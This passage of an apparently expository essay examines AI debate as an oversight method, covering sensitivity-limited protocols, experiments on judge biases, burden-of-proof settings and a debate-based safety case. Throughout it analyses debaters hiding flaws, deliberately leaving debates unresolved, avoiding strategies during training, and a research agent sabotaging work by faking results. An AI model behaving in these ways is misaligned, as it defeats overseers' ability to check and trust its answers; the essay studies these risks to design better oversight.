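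The proof does not depend on what Bob knows, so Alice gains nothing from obfuscation. It also applies to each question separately, whereas the 2025 protocol's guarantee holds only on average. Following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob does not have to adapt to Alice. An honest Alice wins every run as long as she can answer the sub-claims and keep every split within the limit.

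*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves a lower bound on how much checking is necessary. Suppose that a claim is true and that every split in its argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Someone who wants to fool the checker can reverse the conclusion by changing a set of final answers that the checker is unlikely to inspect. The proof shows that such a set exists by drawing a sensitive block at random, in proportion to the weights *w_B*. Any given answer is in the block with probability at most one divided by the total weight. Sensitivities multiply from one level to the next, so the total weight for the whole tree is at least ρ*ᵈ*. A checker who inspects *m* answers therefore hits the random block with probability at most *m*/ρ*ᵈ*, so there is at least one specific block that the checker hits with no more than that probability.

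Unless the checker inspects an answer in that block, the true and the false versions of the claim look identical. A checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases must therefore inspect at least

*m* ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ*ᵈ*

answers. With ρ = 4, *d* = 3 and 99 per cent reliability, this comes to 63, against 293 for the protocol. The bound applies even if the checker can see the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help. It does assume that all the final questions are different, and that the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask a person a question and get an answer.

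A checker with other information could do better. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the opponent in two situations. In the first, the conclusion stays the same if any small fraction of the human answers changes, so the judge can spot-check them, much as Bob does with the papers. In the second, the answers are values of a low-degree polynomial. These values constrain one another so tightly that one question to the source can be enough, provided that the AI system has limited computing power. An ordinary database can be put in this form, but human judgement probably can't. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* remarks that doing so would essentially require reading the code that implements human judgement.

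Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on one of two AI systems to be truthful. This doubt applies less to the October 2026 protocol, because Bob only performs a calculation and makes a random draw. If the linear program is small enough to solve, ordinary software could do his job. The exchange is therefore more like an audit than a debate, and it doesn't use Bob's knowledge of the subject. It is an open question whether a protocol could use that knowledge to get past the lower bound.

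### What Alice has to prove

Under the challenge rule, Alice could meet her burden with any argument of the right form, but the new rules require one that would still hold if it contained some mistakes. If Bob objects that a split is too sensitive, he must still show that it is, but he can calculate the sensitivity from the split itself, without finding a flaw.

The sensitivity limit works somewhat like a standard of proof, and a strict limit rejects some true claims. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers are sound and support Alice, she loses even though she is right about the majority. Developers could raise the limit to 50, but a false claim at that limit takes 228 random checks to catch. At a depth of 3, the factor of 50 becomes 125,000.

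Li and colleagues think that people should be suspicious of any argument that rests on fuzzy judgements and would fail if any one of them changed. That is reasonable for a count of published papers, where a majority of one is weak support. But some claims are true only if several conditions all hold. A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and parties of sound mind, which gives it a sensitivity of 3, low enough to pass. A long mathematical proof or a plan with 100 essential steps would not pass, however carefully Alice had checked it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical sub-claims with computer-verifiable proofs and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would help with long proofs, but plans with many essential steps would still be rejected.

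Limiting the sensitivity of each split is also not enough to exclude fragile arguments, because the number of levels matters as much as the limit. Barnes and Christiano's recipe in formal logic splits a claim in two at each of seven levels. Each split has a sensitivity of 2, which is within a limit of 4, but the sensitivities multiply to 128. Bob would catch the lie on average once in 128 runs and would need 588 runs to catch it with 99 per cent probability, although the judge could read all the steps in 128 checks.

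These proofs also treat the judge's answer as the truth. Suppose the judge makes a random mistake on 1 per cent of the final sub-claims. If an honest Alice must succeed in all 293 runs to win, she would lose about 95 per cent of the time. Having three judges decide each sub-claim by majority would reduce this to about 8 per cent, if their mistakes were independent.

Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. Commenting on the 2025 protocol, Charlie Steiner imagined people who always rate negatively worded claims as improbable, and pointed out that Alice writes the sub-claims. Irving called systematic bias a big issue. He thinks of debate as a faster way to run an enormous human evaluation, so bias that would spoil the full evaluation can also spoil the debate. He hopes that better protocols can withstand some kinds of systematic error. Random sampling does not protect the October 2026 protocol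 if Alice can phrase every final sub-claim so that the judge wrongly agrees with her.

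## What experiments show about speaking order and judges' prior beliefs

The proofs for debate protocols assume that the judge's answers do not depend on who spoke last or on what the judge believed beforehand. Most experiments use a simpler format, with a few rounds of argument judged by a person or another language model. These experiments can test whether speaking order and prior belief affect the judge's answers, and whether having an opponent helps the judge.

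### Speaking first and speaking last

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared sequential and simultaneous debate on 145 questions without an agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on something the military will probably use for mass destruction. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first debater's latest argument before writing its own. In a simultaneous debate, both see only the earlier rounds. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated one another for three rounds, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

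Each of the six pairs of models held 290 sequential debates. If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of them, and the chance of it winning at least 162 would be under 3 per cent. In five of the six pairs, the second debater won far more often than chance would explain. Carro and colleagues point out that the second debater gets an extra chance to attack and has the last word.

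But the first debater had also chosen which side to defend, after reading a description of the judge that the researchers had written to conflict with that model's own opinion. In one example, a model that puts duty before revenge reads that the judge is vindictive and favors vigilante justice. The models often chose the side that would please the judge in the description. The real judge, however, was never given that personality and was told to be objective. The first debater may therefore have argued for revenge to a judge who did not favor it, leaving the second debater with the easier side. Having the other model speak first does not solve this, because the model that speaks first also chooses the side. A cleaner test would assign the sides at random.

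People may favour the first speaker instead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 participants each read one debate about one of four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The speakers alternated, so the second speaker again had the last word, but participants sided with the first about 61 per cent of the time. They were right 63 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 41 per cent when that accuser spoke second.

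Liu and colleagues consider this comparison unconfounded because the culprit's accuser went first in two stories and second in the other two. However, the order never changed within a story, and some stories were much harder than others. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29 per cent on one story to 72 per cent on another. Since there are only six ways to choose two stories out of four, the culprit's accuser would go first in the two easiest stories one time in six by chance, even if order had no effect. The reported *p*-value of less than 0.001 does not account for this, so the experiment is weak evidence about order, despite its many participants.

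Language-model judges can also favour an answer because of where it appears on the page, regardless of which debater wrote first. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that their judges tended to choose answer A over answer B even after the researchers swapped the arguments. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) describes a different bias in GPT-3.5, which still favoured the side supporting the motion after the researchers had removed the effects of position and labels. With such a judge, the debater opposing the motion has the heavier burden regardless of speaking order.

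Order can affect the debaters too. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three agents leaned further right in the early rounds if the Republican spoke first, and further left if the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, the difference had mostly disappeared. No judge gave a verdict in these debates, so they show only that an early influence on the debaters can fade.

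The usual remedy is to show the judge each simultaneous debate twice, with the arguments in both orders, and average the verdicts, as Carro and colleagues did. Swapping the order does not work for a sequential debate, because a reply would then come before the argument it answers. Researchers instead have to run the debate again with the other model opening.

Swapping or randomising the speaking order makes a comparison between two debaters fairer, but it does not make each verdict more reliable. Suppose a judge finds the right answer in 80 debates out of 100 and picks whoever speaks first in the other 20. A random order favours neither the right answer nor the wrong one on average, but the judge still gets about 10 of those 20 wrong. Judging each debate in both orders would identify the 20, because their verdicts would change with the order, but it would not show which answer was right.

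### Judges who start with an opinion

An experiment can show whether debate changes a judge's mind only if it records what the judge thought beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 Americans to assess claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They first judged a claim true or false and stated their confidence. Then they either questioned two GPT-4o debaters, who argued for opposite answers, or went through consultancy, in which a single GPT-4o consultant argued for an assigned answer that was right half the time. They then judged the claim again.

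Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. So argument can correct people, but the results depended heavily on the judge's initial beliefs.

| Judge's first answer | Confidence in it | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Low | 88% | 59% |
| Right | Moderate | 80% | 64% |
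| Right | Strong | 87% | 73% |
| Wrong | Low | 62% | 54% |
| Wrong | Moderate | 50% | 47% |
| Wrong | Strong | 33% | 42% |

The debater arguing for the truth won 87 per cent of the time when the judge already strongly agreed with that side, and 33 per cent of the time when the judge strongly disagreed. The rules did not give the two debaters different burdens of proof. Some of the gap in win rates may come from the claims rather than the judges, since a false claim that seems true at first may also have more persuasive arguments in its favour. But among judges who started with a wrong answer, debate corrected the more confident ones less often.

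Debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to abandon right answers. When a consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had started out right, the judge was persuaded about half the time. In debates, 12 to 20 per cent of judges who started out right ended up wrong. For judges who started out wrong, the differences between debate and consultancy were not statistically significant at any level of confidence.

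In the debate sessions, the sceptics' first answers were nearly as accurate as those of the mainstream participants (62.0 against 64.2 per cent), so their general doubts about COVID-19 did not make them wrong about most of these claims. Final accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 points for the sceptics. The paper is inconsistent about whether the smaller difference is significant, giving *p* = 0.2 in the main text and *p* < 0.01 in a figure caption.

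The participants were also too confident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80 per cent sure. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. Participants scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always claimed to be 50 per cent sure would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than the participants did after debate but better than they did after consultancy.

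The judge in the experiment on moral dilemmas may have had strong prior beliefs too. In simultaneous debates, it gave 24 verdicts on each question, across different pairs of models and both orders of presentation. On average, 84.5 per cent of its verdicts on a question favoured the same side, whereas a judge who tossed a coin would average about 58 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. That is plausible, but they did not ask the judge for its opinion before the debates, and one side of a dilemma may have better arguments. In consultancy, where a single advocate argues, the figure was lower, at 77.7 per cent. Perhaps two opposing cases roughly cancel out and leave the judge near its prior belief, while a single advocate can move it either way.

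A judge may also have an opinion about the AI system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Such a person has good reason to presume that the model's answer is right. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, an oversight method that gives 85 per cent accuracy is worse than accepting every answer. Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare oversight methods with simply deferring to the model. They also reanalysed earlier, more optimistic results and found that the human evaluators probably benefited from knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

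### Whether an opponent helps

The first encouraging results came from reading comprehension tasks in which the debaters could read a passage and the judge could not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and their non-expert human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive.

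Debate helps less when the judge can read the passage too, so some of the early gain probably came from debaters finding useful quotations. Kenton and colleagues (2024) later tested weak language-model judges on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. They found much smaller gains over consultancy, and sometimes none. Consultancy was also easy to beat in many of these experiments, because the consultant often had to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

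In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) withheld no information from the judge and let the AI systems give their own views. A proposer solved a problem and defended its solution. In debate, a critic then said whether it agreed; consultancy omitted this step. The judge, always a weaker model than the proposer, decided whether the solution was correct. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

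Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. With Qwen3.5-122B as proposer and critic and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B as judge, the judge scored 66.1 out of 100 when it saw only the solution, 69.2 with consultancy, 84.6 when it saw the solution and the critic's opening statement, and 83.3 after a full debate. The gains in points for all five pairs of models were as follows.

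| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debate over consultancy | Critic's opening over solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | +2.3 |

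The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant, although the experiment could have missed gains of up to about 3 to 5 points. Elasky and colleagues think debate helped the first three judges because the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and because the judge checked what the critic said. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of the transcripts the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 per cent, and mostly summarised what the debaters had said.

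Five pairs are too few to establish this explanation, but another test supports its first part. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller Qwen model as judge, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. Debate's score hardly changed, while consultancy's rose because the new judge needed less help. Adding a second independent consultant, which gave the judge more argument but no disagreement, did not have the same effect as adding a critic. It made no significant difference with one pair of Qwen models and made the judge worse with the other.

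Such experiments need a reliable answer key. In earlier work on another set of programming tasks, judges who had seen a debate approved 90 per cent of the solutions that were marked wrong, while judges who saw only the solution approved 30 per cent. The researchers traced much of the high approval rate after debate to faulty tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge approved, but the test marked their solutions wrong.

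### Two rival answers or one answer on trial

These designs also place the burden of proof differently. In the detective stories, the moral dilemmas and the reading-comprehension debates, the judge must pick one of two answers, so a debater only has to be more convincing than the opponent. This is reasonable if one answer has to be right, as with the claim that cloth masks work less well and its negation. It is riskier with two suspects, since both accusations may be weak, like the two theories in the *Popi M* case.

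Elasky and colleagues had the judge decide whether a single answer was correct. The judge could reject a solution without knowing a better one, but needed to know what to do when unsure. For the programming problems, they instructed the judge to demand a concrete input on which the program fails before marking it wrong, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. This put the burden of proof on whoever said that the solution was wrong.

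When the judges saw only the solution, Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini approved too many solutions, while Opus 4.5 rejected too many. The critic's opening statement cut Qwen3.5-35B's approval of wrong solutions by 35.0 points and raised Opus 4.5's approval of correct ones by 33.3 points. A critic that agrees with a correct solution can therefore be as useful as one that attacks a wrong solution, but only a design with a single answer lets the critic agree.

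Speaking order is harder to study in this design. The critic cannot assess a solution before the proposer has written it, so the proposer always goes first. An advantage for the proposer could come from its role or from speaking first, and having the debaters swap roles would not show which.

Elasky and colleagues gave some judges a simpler prompt that removed the instructions setting the burden of proof (the demand for a failing input and the advice to lean towards "correct"). It also removed an order to check the solution independently and a warning to treat the proposer's defence as biased, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the burden. For Qwen3.5-35B, the simpler prompt raised the score by 8.5 points when the judge saw only the solution and by 8.2 points in consultancy, but made little difference in debate. For gpt-oss-20B, it lowered the score in all four setups, although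 some of that drop came from verdicts in the wrong format.

A high standard of proof offers little protection if the judge can meet it with made-up evidence. Before the change, Qwen3.5-35B sometimes overruled two debaters who both rightly said that a solution was correct. It tended to invent an input on which the solution supposedly failed, often making arithmetic mistakes in the process.

Because the four instructions were removed together, the results do not show what effect the burden of proof had. None of these experiments changed only the burden of proof. An experiment could do so by telling a judge to accept each solution unless someone shows it is wrong, and telling a fresh copy of the judge, given the same transcripts, to reject each solution unless someone shows it is right. The share of verdicts that differ would show how often the burden decides the outcome.

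### Debaters trained to win

In most of these experiments, the debaters were ordinary models following instructions rather than models trained to win. Trained debaters could not learn to speak first if the order were random, but the second speaker could learn to save its best attack for the last turn. Trained debaters could also easily learn a writing style that helps them win.

Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches in their detective debates to be wordier, use more jargon, contain fallacies, or keep returning to facts from the opening. On average, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. This comparison is more reliable than the one about speaking order because the researchers rewrote each side in every story.

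The experiment used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models in the intended direction and none in the other. Randomly chosen jargon would probably have less effect. But training also favours whatever works, so the selected debates may better show what a trained debater would write. Only 30 per cent of participants who read a rewritten debate could tell which side had changed. Those who could chose that side less often than other participants did (48 against 63 per cent of the time), but they were no better at identifying the culprit, because distrusting a manipulative speaker does not help when that speaker is right.

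More encouragingly, judges became more accurate when Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to win debates against copies of themselves. Judges were also more accurate with Khan and colleagues' more persuasive debaters. Training debaters to win can therefore help the correct side, at least where a debater can win by finding better evidence. Whether it also does so when the judge cannot check the evidence has to be tested separately, with trained models.

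These experiments also cannot show which parts of a debate are safe to remove. In the three pairs for which debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases whether it saw the full debate or only the critic's opening statement. The rebuttals therefore seemed to add little, but these critics had not been trained to win. A critic trained to win might be less truthful if the proposer could not reply.

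## Choosing what happens when a debate settles nothing

Elasky and colleagues told a judge to demand an input on which a program fails, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Their prompt set what the critic had to produce, how sure the judge had to be, and what the judge should say when unsure. People call each of these the burden of proof. A developer who designs a debate can and must set them separately, because the debate still needs a result when nobody can find the flaw.

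### Four settings

Take an invented example in which Alice says that a program has no security hole and Bob doubts it. Four settings affect what happens:

1. **Who must answer a challenge.** Alice may have to explain why a line of code is safe when Bob asks, or Bob may have to name an attack.
2. **The judge's starting credence**, which is the probability the judge gives Alice's answer before the debate.
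3. **The credence needed to accept the answer**, which is the standard of proof.
4. **The default**, if the judge's credence ends up too low to accept the answer and too high to reject it.

Suppose Alice has to answer challenges, and the judge starts with a probability of 0.5 that the program is safe. The judge accepts at 0.8 or above, rejects at 0.2 or below, and otherwise gives no answer. Alice's explanation is three times as likely if the program is safe as if it is not, so the judge ends at 0.75 and gives no answer. The table changes one setting at a time.

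| Change | Judge's final credence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | No answer |
| Bob must name an attack, so Alice explains nothing | 0.5 | No answer |
| The judge starts at 0.7 | 0.875 | Accept |
| The judge accepts at 0.7 | 0.75 | Accept |
| The default is to reject | 0.75 | Reject |

In the second row, I assume Bob has had no time to look for an attack, so his failure to name one is not evidence that the program is safe.

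Debaters have reasons to say different things under different defaults, so the last two settings may not reduce to one. If debaters said the same things whatever the default was, accepting by default would give the same verdicts as accepting every answer whose credence is above 0.2, and rejecting by default would give the same verdicts as accepting only those above 0.8.

### What a judge can learn from silence

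Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, show that what a court should infer from silence depends on the default ruling. Suppose both sides in a negligence case have a videotape that proves what happened. The court has not seen it, and both sides expect the court to rule for the plaintiff if nobody plays it. If nobody does, the court should conclude that the defendant was negligent, because a careful defendant would have played the tape. This holds whether the court needs to be 1 per cent or 99 per cent sure. If both sides had expected the court to rule for the defendant, silence would have shown that he was careful.

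Hay and Spier use "burden of proof" to mean a duty to produce evidence or lose, which combines the first and fourth settings. Their model assumes that both parties know what the evidence shows, that it settles the question, that the court sees all of it or none, and that either party would pay to present it if they had to in order to win. Under these assumptions, the party with the burden presents the evidence only if it is favourable to them, and the other party never presents it.

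The court therefore reaches the right verdict wherever it puts the burden, and the only thing left to minimise is the cost of presenting evidence. If *p* is the probability that the defendant was negligent, the plaintiff should have the burden when

*p* × (plaintiff's cost of proof) < (1 − *p*) × (defendant's cost of proof).

Suppose it costs a patient five times as much to prove that a surgeon was careless as it costs the surgeon to prove that he was careful. The patient should have the burden of proof only if the probability of carelessness is below 1/6. A failed operation may leave the probability below 1/6, since careful surgeons' operations sometimes fail too. An instrument left inside the patient would probably raise it well above 1/6. So the best allocation depends on how plausible the claim is and how much it would cost each side to prove its case, not on the order in which the parties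 speak.

Hay and Spier find that either allocation of the burden can sustain itself even if the court doesn't commit to a rule and simply follows its beliefs about what the silence means. This is because each party acts on what it expects the court to conclude. Announcing the burden in advance lets everyone know which allocation to expect. The economists Demougin and Fluet similarly treat guidance about the burden as a way to coordinate the parties and the court when the ordinary civil standard could lead to an inefficient result. They add that such guidance is unnecessary if the court may take a more active part in the inquiry.

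None of this explains what to do with any remaining doubt. Sanchirico (1996) complained in *The Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation* that earlier work did not convincingly explain why a court's uncertainty should count against one party in particular. Hay and Spier's model has no such uncertainty, because whoever has the burden can always prove a true claim. When Alice hides one false step among 100, Bob cannot be relied on to prove that her argument is flawed, so the judge learns almost nothing from his silence.

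### When the judge can hear only two arguments

A debate can also leave doubt because it is too short. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) ask which rules produce the fewest mistakes when a listener can hear only two arguments. In one of their examples, an expert compares two television channels and writes five reports, one for each weekday, on which channel is better that day. The channel that wins at least three days is better overall. Two debaters know all five reports, and the listener knows none. Each debater can quote only reports that favour his own channel, and cannot lie about them.

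The five reports can come out in 32 ways. If one debater speaks alone and wins by quoting any two favourable reports, the listener makes 10 mistakes, one for each way in which exactly two days favour that debater's channel. The listener can reduce this to four by requiring that both reports come from Monday to Wednesday, or both from Thursday and Friday. If the two debaters speak at the same time, with one report each, the best rule makes five mistakes. If one quotes a report and the other then replies, the best rule makes only three:

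| First debater quotes | Second debater wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

If the first debater's channel is better on both Monday and Tuesday, he can win by quoting Monday, because his opponent cannot answer with Tuesday. The listener treats a reply about any other day as an admission that the first debater's channel is also better on Tuesday. The listener reaches the wrong decision if Monday and Tuesday are the only days on which that channel is better.

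The listener would do much worse by ignoring which days the debaters quote. In a debate with one reply, both debaters can quote something in 30 of the 32 cases, so a rule based only on whether each has spoken must give the same verdict in all 30, and that verdict is wrong in 15 of them.

The best rule therefore depends on the content of the arguments, but in a different way from Walton's or Rescher's. The reports are independent and equally good evidence, so none starts out as more plausible or more important. The result depends instead on which argument a reply answers. In the table, neither Monday nor Wednesday answers the other, so the first debater wins if he quotes one and his opponent replies with the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their game includes a pair like this.

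Glazer and Rubinstein also asked 58 students whether a favourable report about Wednesday or one about Thursday would better answer a report about Tuesday. About 69 per cent chose Wednesday. This is little evidence that people follow optimal rules, and Glazer and Rubinstein say that more experiments are needed. People may also be unable to apply an optimal rule that is hard to put into words. Another of their examples has arguments about five cities, two of them in the Far East. Among rules for replies that mention only whether a city is in the Far East, the best makes seven mistakes.

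A small change to the game removes all the mistakes. The first debater names three days without proving anything, and the second wins only by quoting a report that shows one of them to be wrong. If the first debater's channel is better on three days, he can name those. Otherwise at least one of the days he names is false. The objector has the burden of proof, and the listener accepts by default and reads at most one report. This is close to the idea behind AI debate. The change works because the second debater always knows which day is false and can prove it.

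### Accept, reject or give no answer

In another invented example, Bob cannot always find the flaw. Alice gives 1,000 answers, and the debates settle 800 of them correctly. The judge accepts 640 sound answers and rejects 160 flawed ones. The other 200 debates settle nothing. Experts later spend months checking those 200 answers and find that 140 are sound and 60 are flawed.

| Default | Flawed answers accepted | Sound answers rejected | Questions left open |
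|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Accepting all 200 makes fewer mistakes than rejecting them all. But if a false acceptance does harm *a* and a false rejection does harm *r*, rejecting them does less harm when 60*a* > 140*r*, meaning a false acceptance is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a false rejection. (The earlier formula gives the same result for an answer with a probability of 0.7.) If Alice's answers are that certain programs are safe to install on a hospital's computers, the ratio could easily be higher than 2.3.

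Giving no answer is useful if it leads to something better than a guess. Let *s* be the loss from leaving a question open, for example because a human expert then has to look at the program. With *r* = 1 and *a* = 10, the total loss is 600 for accepting, 140 for rejecting, and 200*s* for giving no answer, so giving no answer is the best option if *s* is below 0.7. If the hospital refuses to install any program without a clear verdict, giving no answer has the same effect as rejecting and leads to the same loss. Sometimes a question can't be left open, as in the *Popi M* case, where the insurers had to either pay the owners or not.

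### Why the numbers change in training

The 60 and the 140 come from debaters who have not yet learned to exploit the default. Suppose a debater gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the default is to accept Alice's answer, so an unresolved debate is worth 1 to her. A debate she expects to win with probability *p* is worth 2*p* − 1, which is less than 1 unless she is certain to win. She therefore gains by leaving debates unresolved even when she is probably right, and gains most when she is wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes the same incentive to obfuscate in earlier debate protocols.

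If training teaches Alice to hide the flaws in half of the 160 answers that the judge used to reject, the number of flawed answers in unresolved debates rises from 60 to 140. If the default is to reject, Bob has an incentive to leave debates unresolved. Suppose he learns to confuse the judge in half of the 640 debates that Alice used to win. The unresolved debates then include 460 sound answers, up from 140.

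| | Accept by default | Reject by default |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before training | 60 | 140 |
| Mistakes after training | 140 | 460 |
| Cost before training, if *a* = 3 and *r* = 1 | 180 | 140 |
| Cost after training, if *a* = 3 and *r* = 1 | 420 | 460 |

In this example, a developer who compared the defaults before training would choose to reject and end up with the worse default. Measuring again after training may not help. With debaters trained under the default of rejecting, the 520 unresolved answers are 460 sound and 60 flawed, so accepting them appears much better, at 180 against 460. Once the developer switches, Alice starts hiding flaws and the figure for accepting rises to 420. The developer has to evaluate each default with debaters trained under it, and the result depends on which side can more easily confuse the judge. My "half" is a guess in both cases.

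If an unsettled debate produces no answer and both debaters score zero, a debater who expects to win has no incentive to leave the debate unsettled. A debater who expects to lose still does, since zero is better than −1. If Alice hides half of her flaws and Bob confuses half of the debates he would have lost, 600 of the 1,000 questions go unanswered. The developer could deduct points from both debaters for every unanswered question, but an honest Alice would then lose points whenever Bob stalled successfully.

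A more promising approach is to prevent the debater who benefits from the default from triggering it. The sensitivity limit in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* does this. Bob would gain by making Alice's arguments look fragile, but he cannot, because the sensitivity follows from her own split and answers. By contrast, either debater can confuse a judge, and judges who begin with strong opinions favour the debater on their side from the start.

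### What a developer would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for about 12 hours, in which it does one or two weeks of human work. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the developer resets the data centre. To argue that this is safe, the developer must defend four claims:

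1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. During use, with continued training, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first two claims deal with the problem in the invented example. With acceptance as the default, the developer would have acted on 840 answers before training, of which 60 (about 7 per cent) were wrong. After training, it would have acted on 920, of which 140 (about 15 per cent) were wrong. If the developer measures the error rate while Alice is still learning to hide flaws, the rate can be higher once she has learned.

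Alice might also stop learning on purpose. If she avoids trying a strategy during training, training cannot reinforce or correct it, and the measured error rate may understate how often she could err later. Bob could likewise avoid good counterarguments that he doesn't want people to know about. The developer therefore needs evidence that neither is passing up large rewards. One proposed test is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed and see whether her reward falls. The sketch says that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, and calls this a major gap.

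For the second claim, the developer cannot check the system's answers against the truth, because anyone who could do that would not need debate. The plan is to compare them with the answers people would reach by judging every branch of every possible argument, which would take an enormous amount of work. The developer has to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this exhaustive process and also argue that the process is mostly right, which it may not be if the judges share a bias.

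The fourth claim turns an error rate into a number of harmful acts. Let *Z* be the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage the research. The developer counts every error as a bad action and then has to show that the agent is very unlikely to make *Z* of them in one run. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and ε is 1 per cent, it makes 10 errors on average, so the developer could not show this for a *Z* of 5. The developer could show it for a *Z* of 50 if the errors were independent. But the average would also be 1 per cent if the agent behaved perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth. Continued training should make it harder for the agent to behave badly throughout a run, if the updates come often enough and debate catches the bad actions.

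The developer uses one default for the agent's actions and another for its finished paper. The developer debates every action and uses the results to retrain the agent, but the agent acts without waiting for the verdict, so in effect the developer accepts the action. That is tolerable inside a sealed data centre that the developer will soon reset. The finished paper can influence people outside, so the developer uses it only if it passes all of *n* separate debates. If a flawed paper had a 30 per cent chance of passing each debate and a sound one a 95 per cent chance, then with five independent debates the flawed paper would pass all five about once in 400 tries and the sound one about 77 per cent of the time. If no debater can find the flaw, the debates are not independent, and the flawed paper may pass them all.

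*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on the third default for questions without a stable argument, claiming that prover-estimator debate returns no answer to them. In the published game, however, an unstable argument only leaves an honest Alice with a poor payoff, so the developer still needs a rule for telling users that the question is open. The developer should also report the share of questions the system answers alongside its error rate, because a system that never answers has an error rate of zero. If the open questions are mostly the important ones, people will be tempted to answer them by other methods, which the safety case does not cover.
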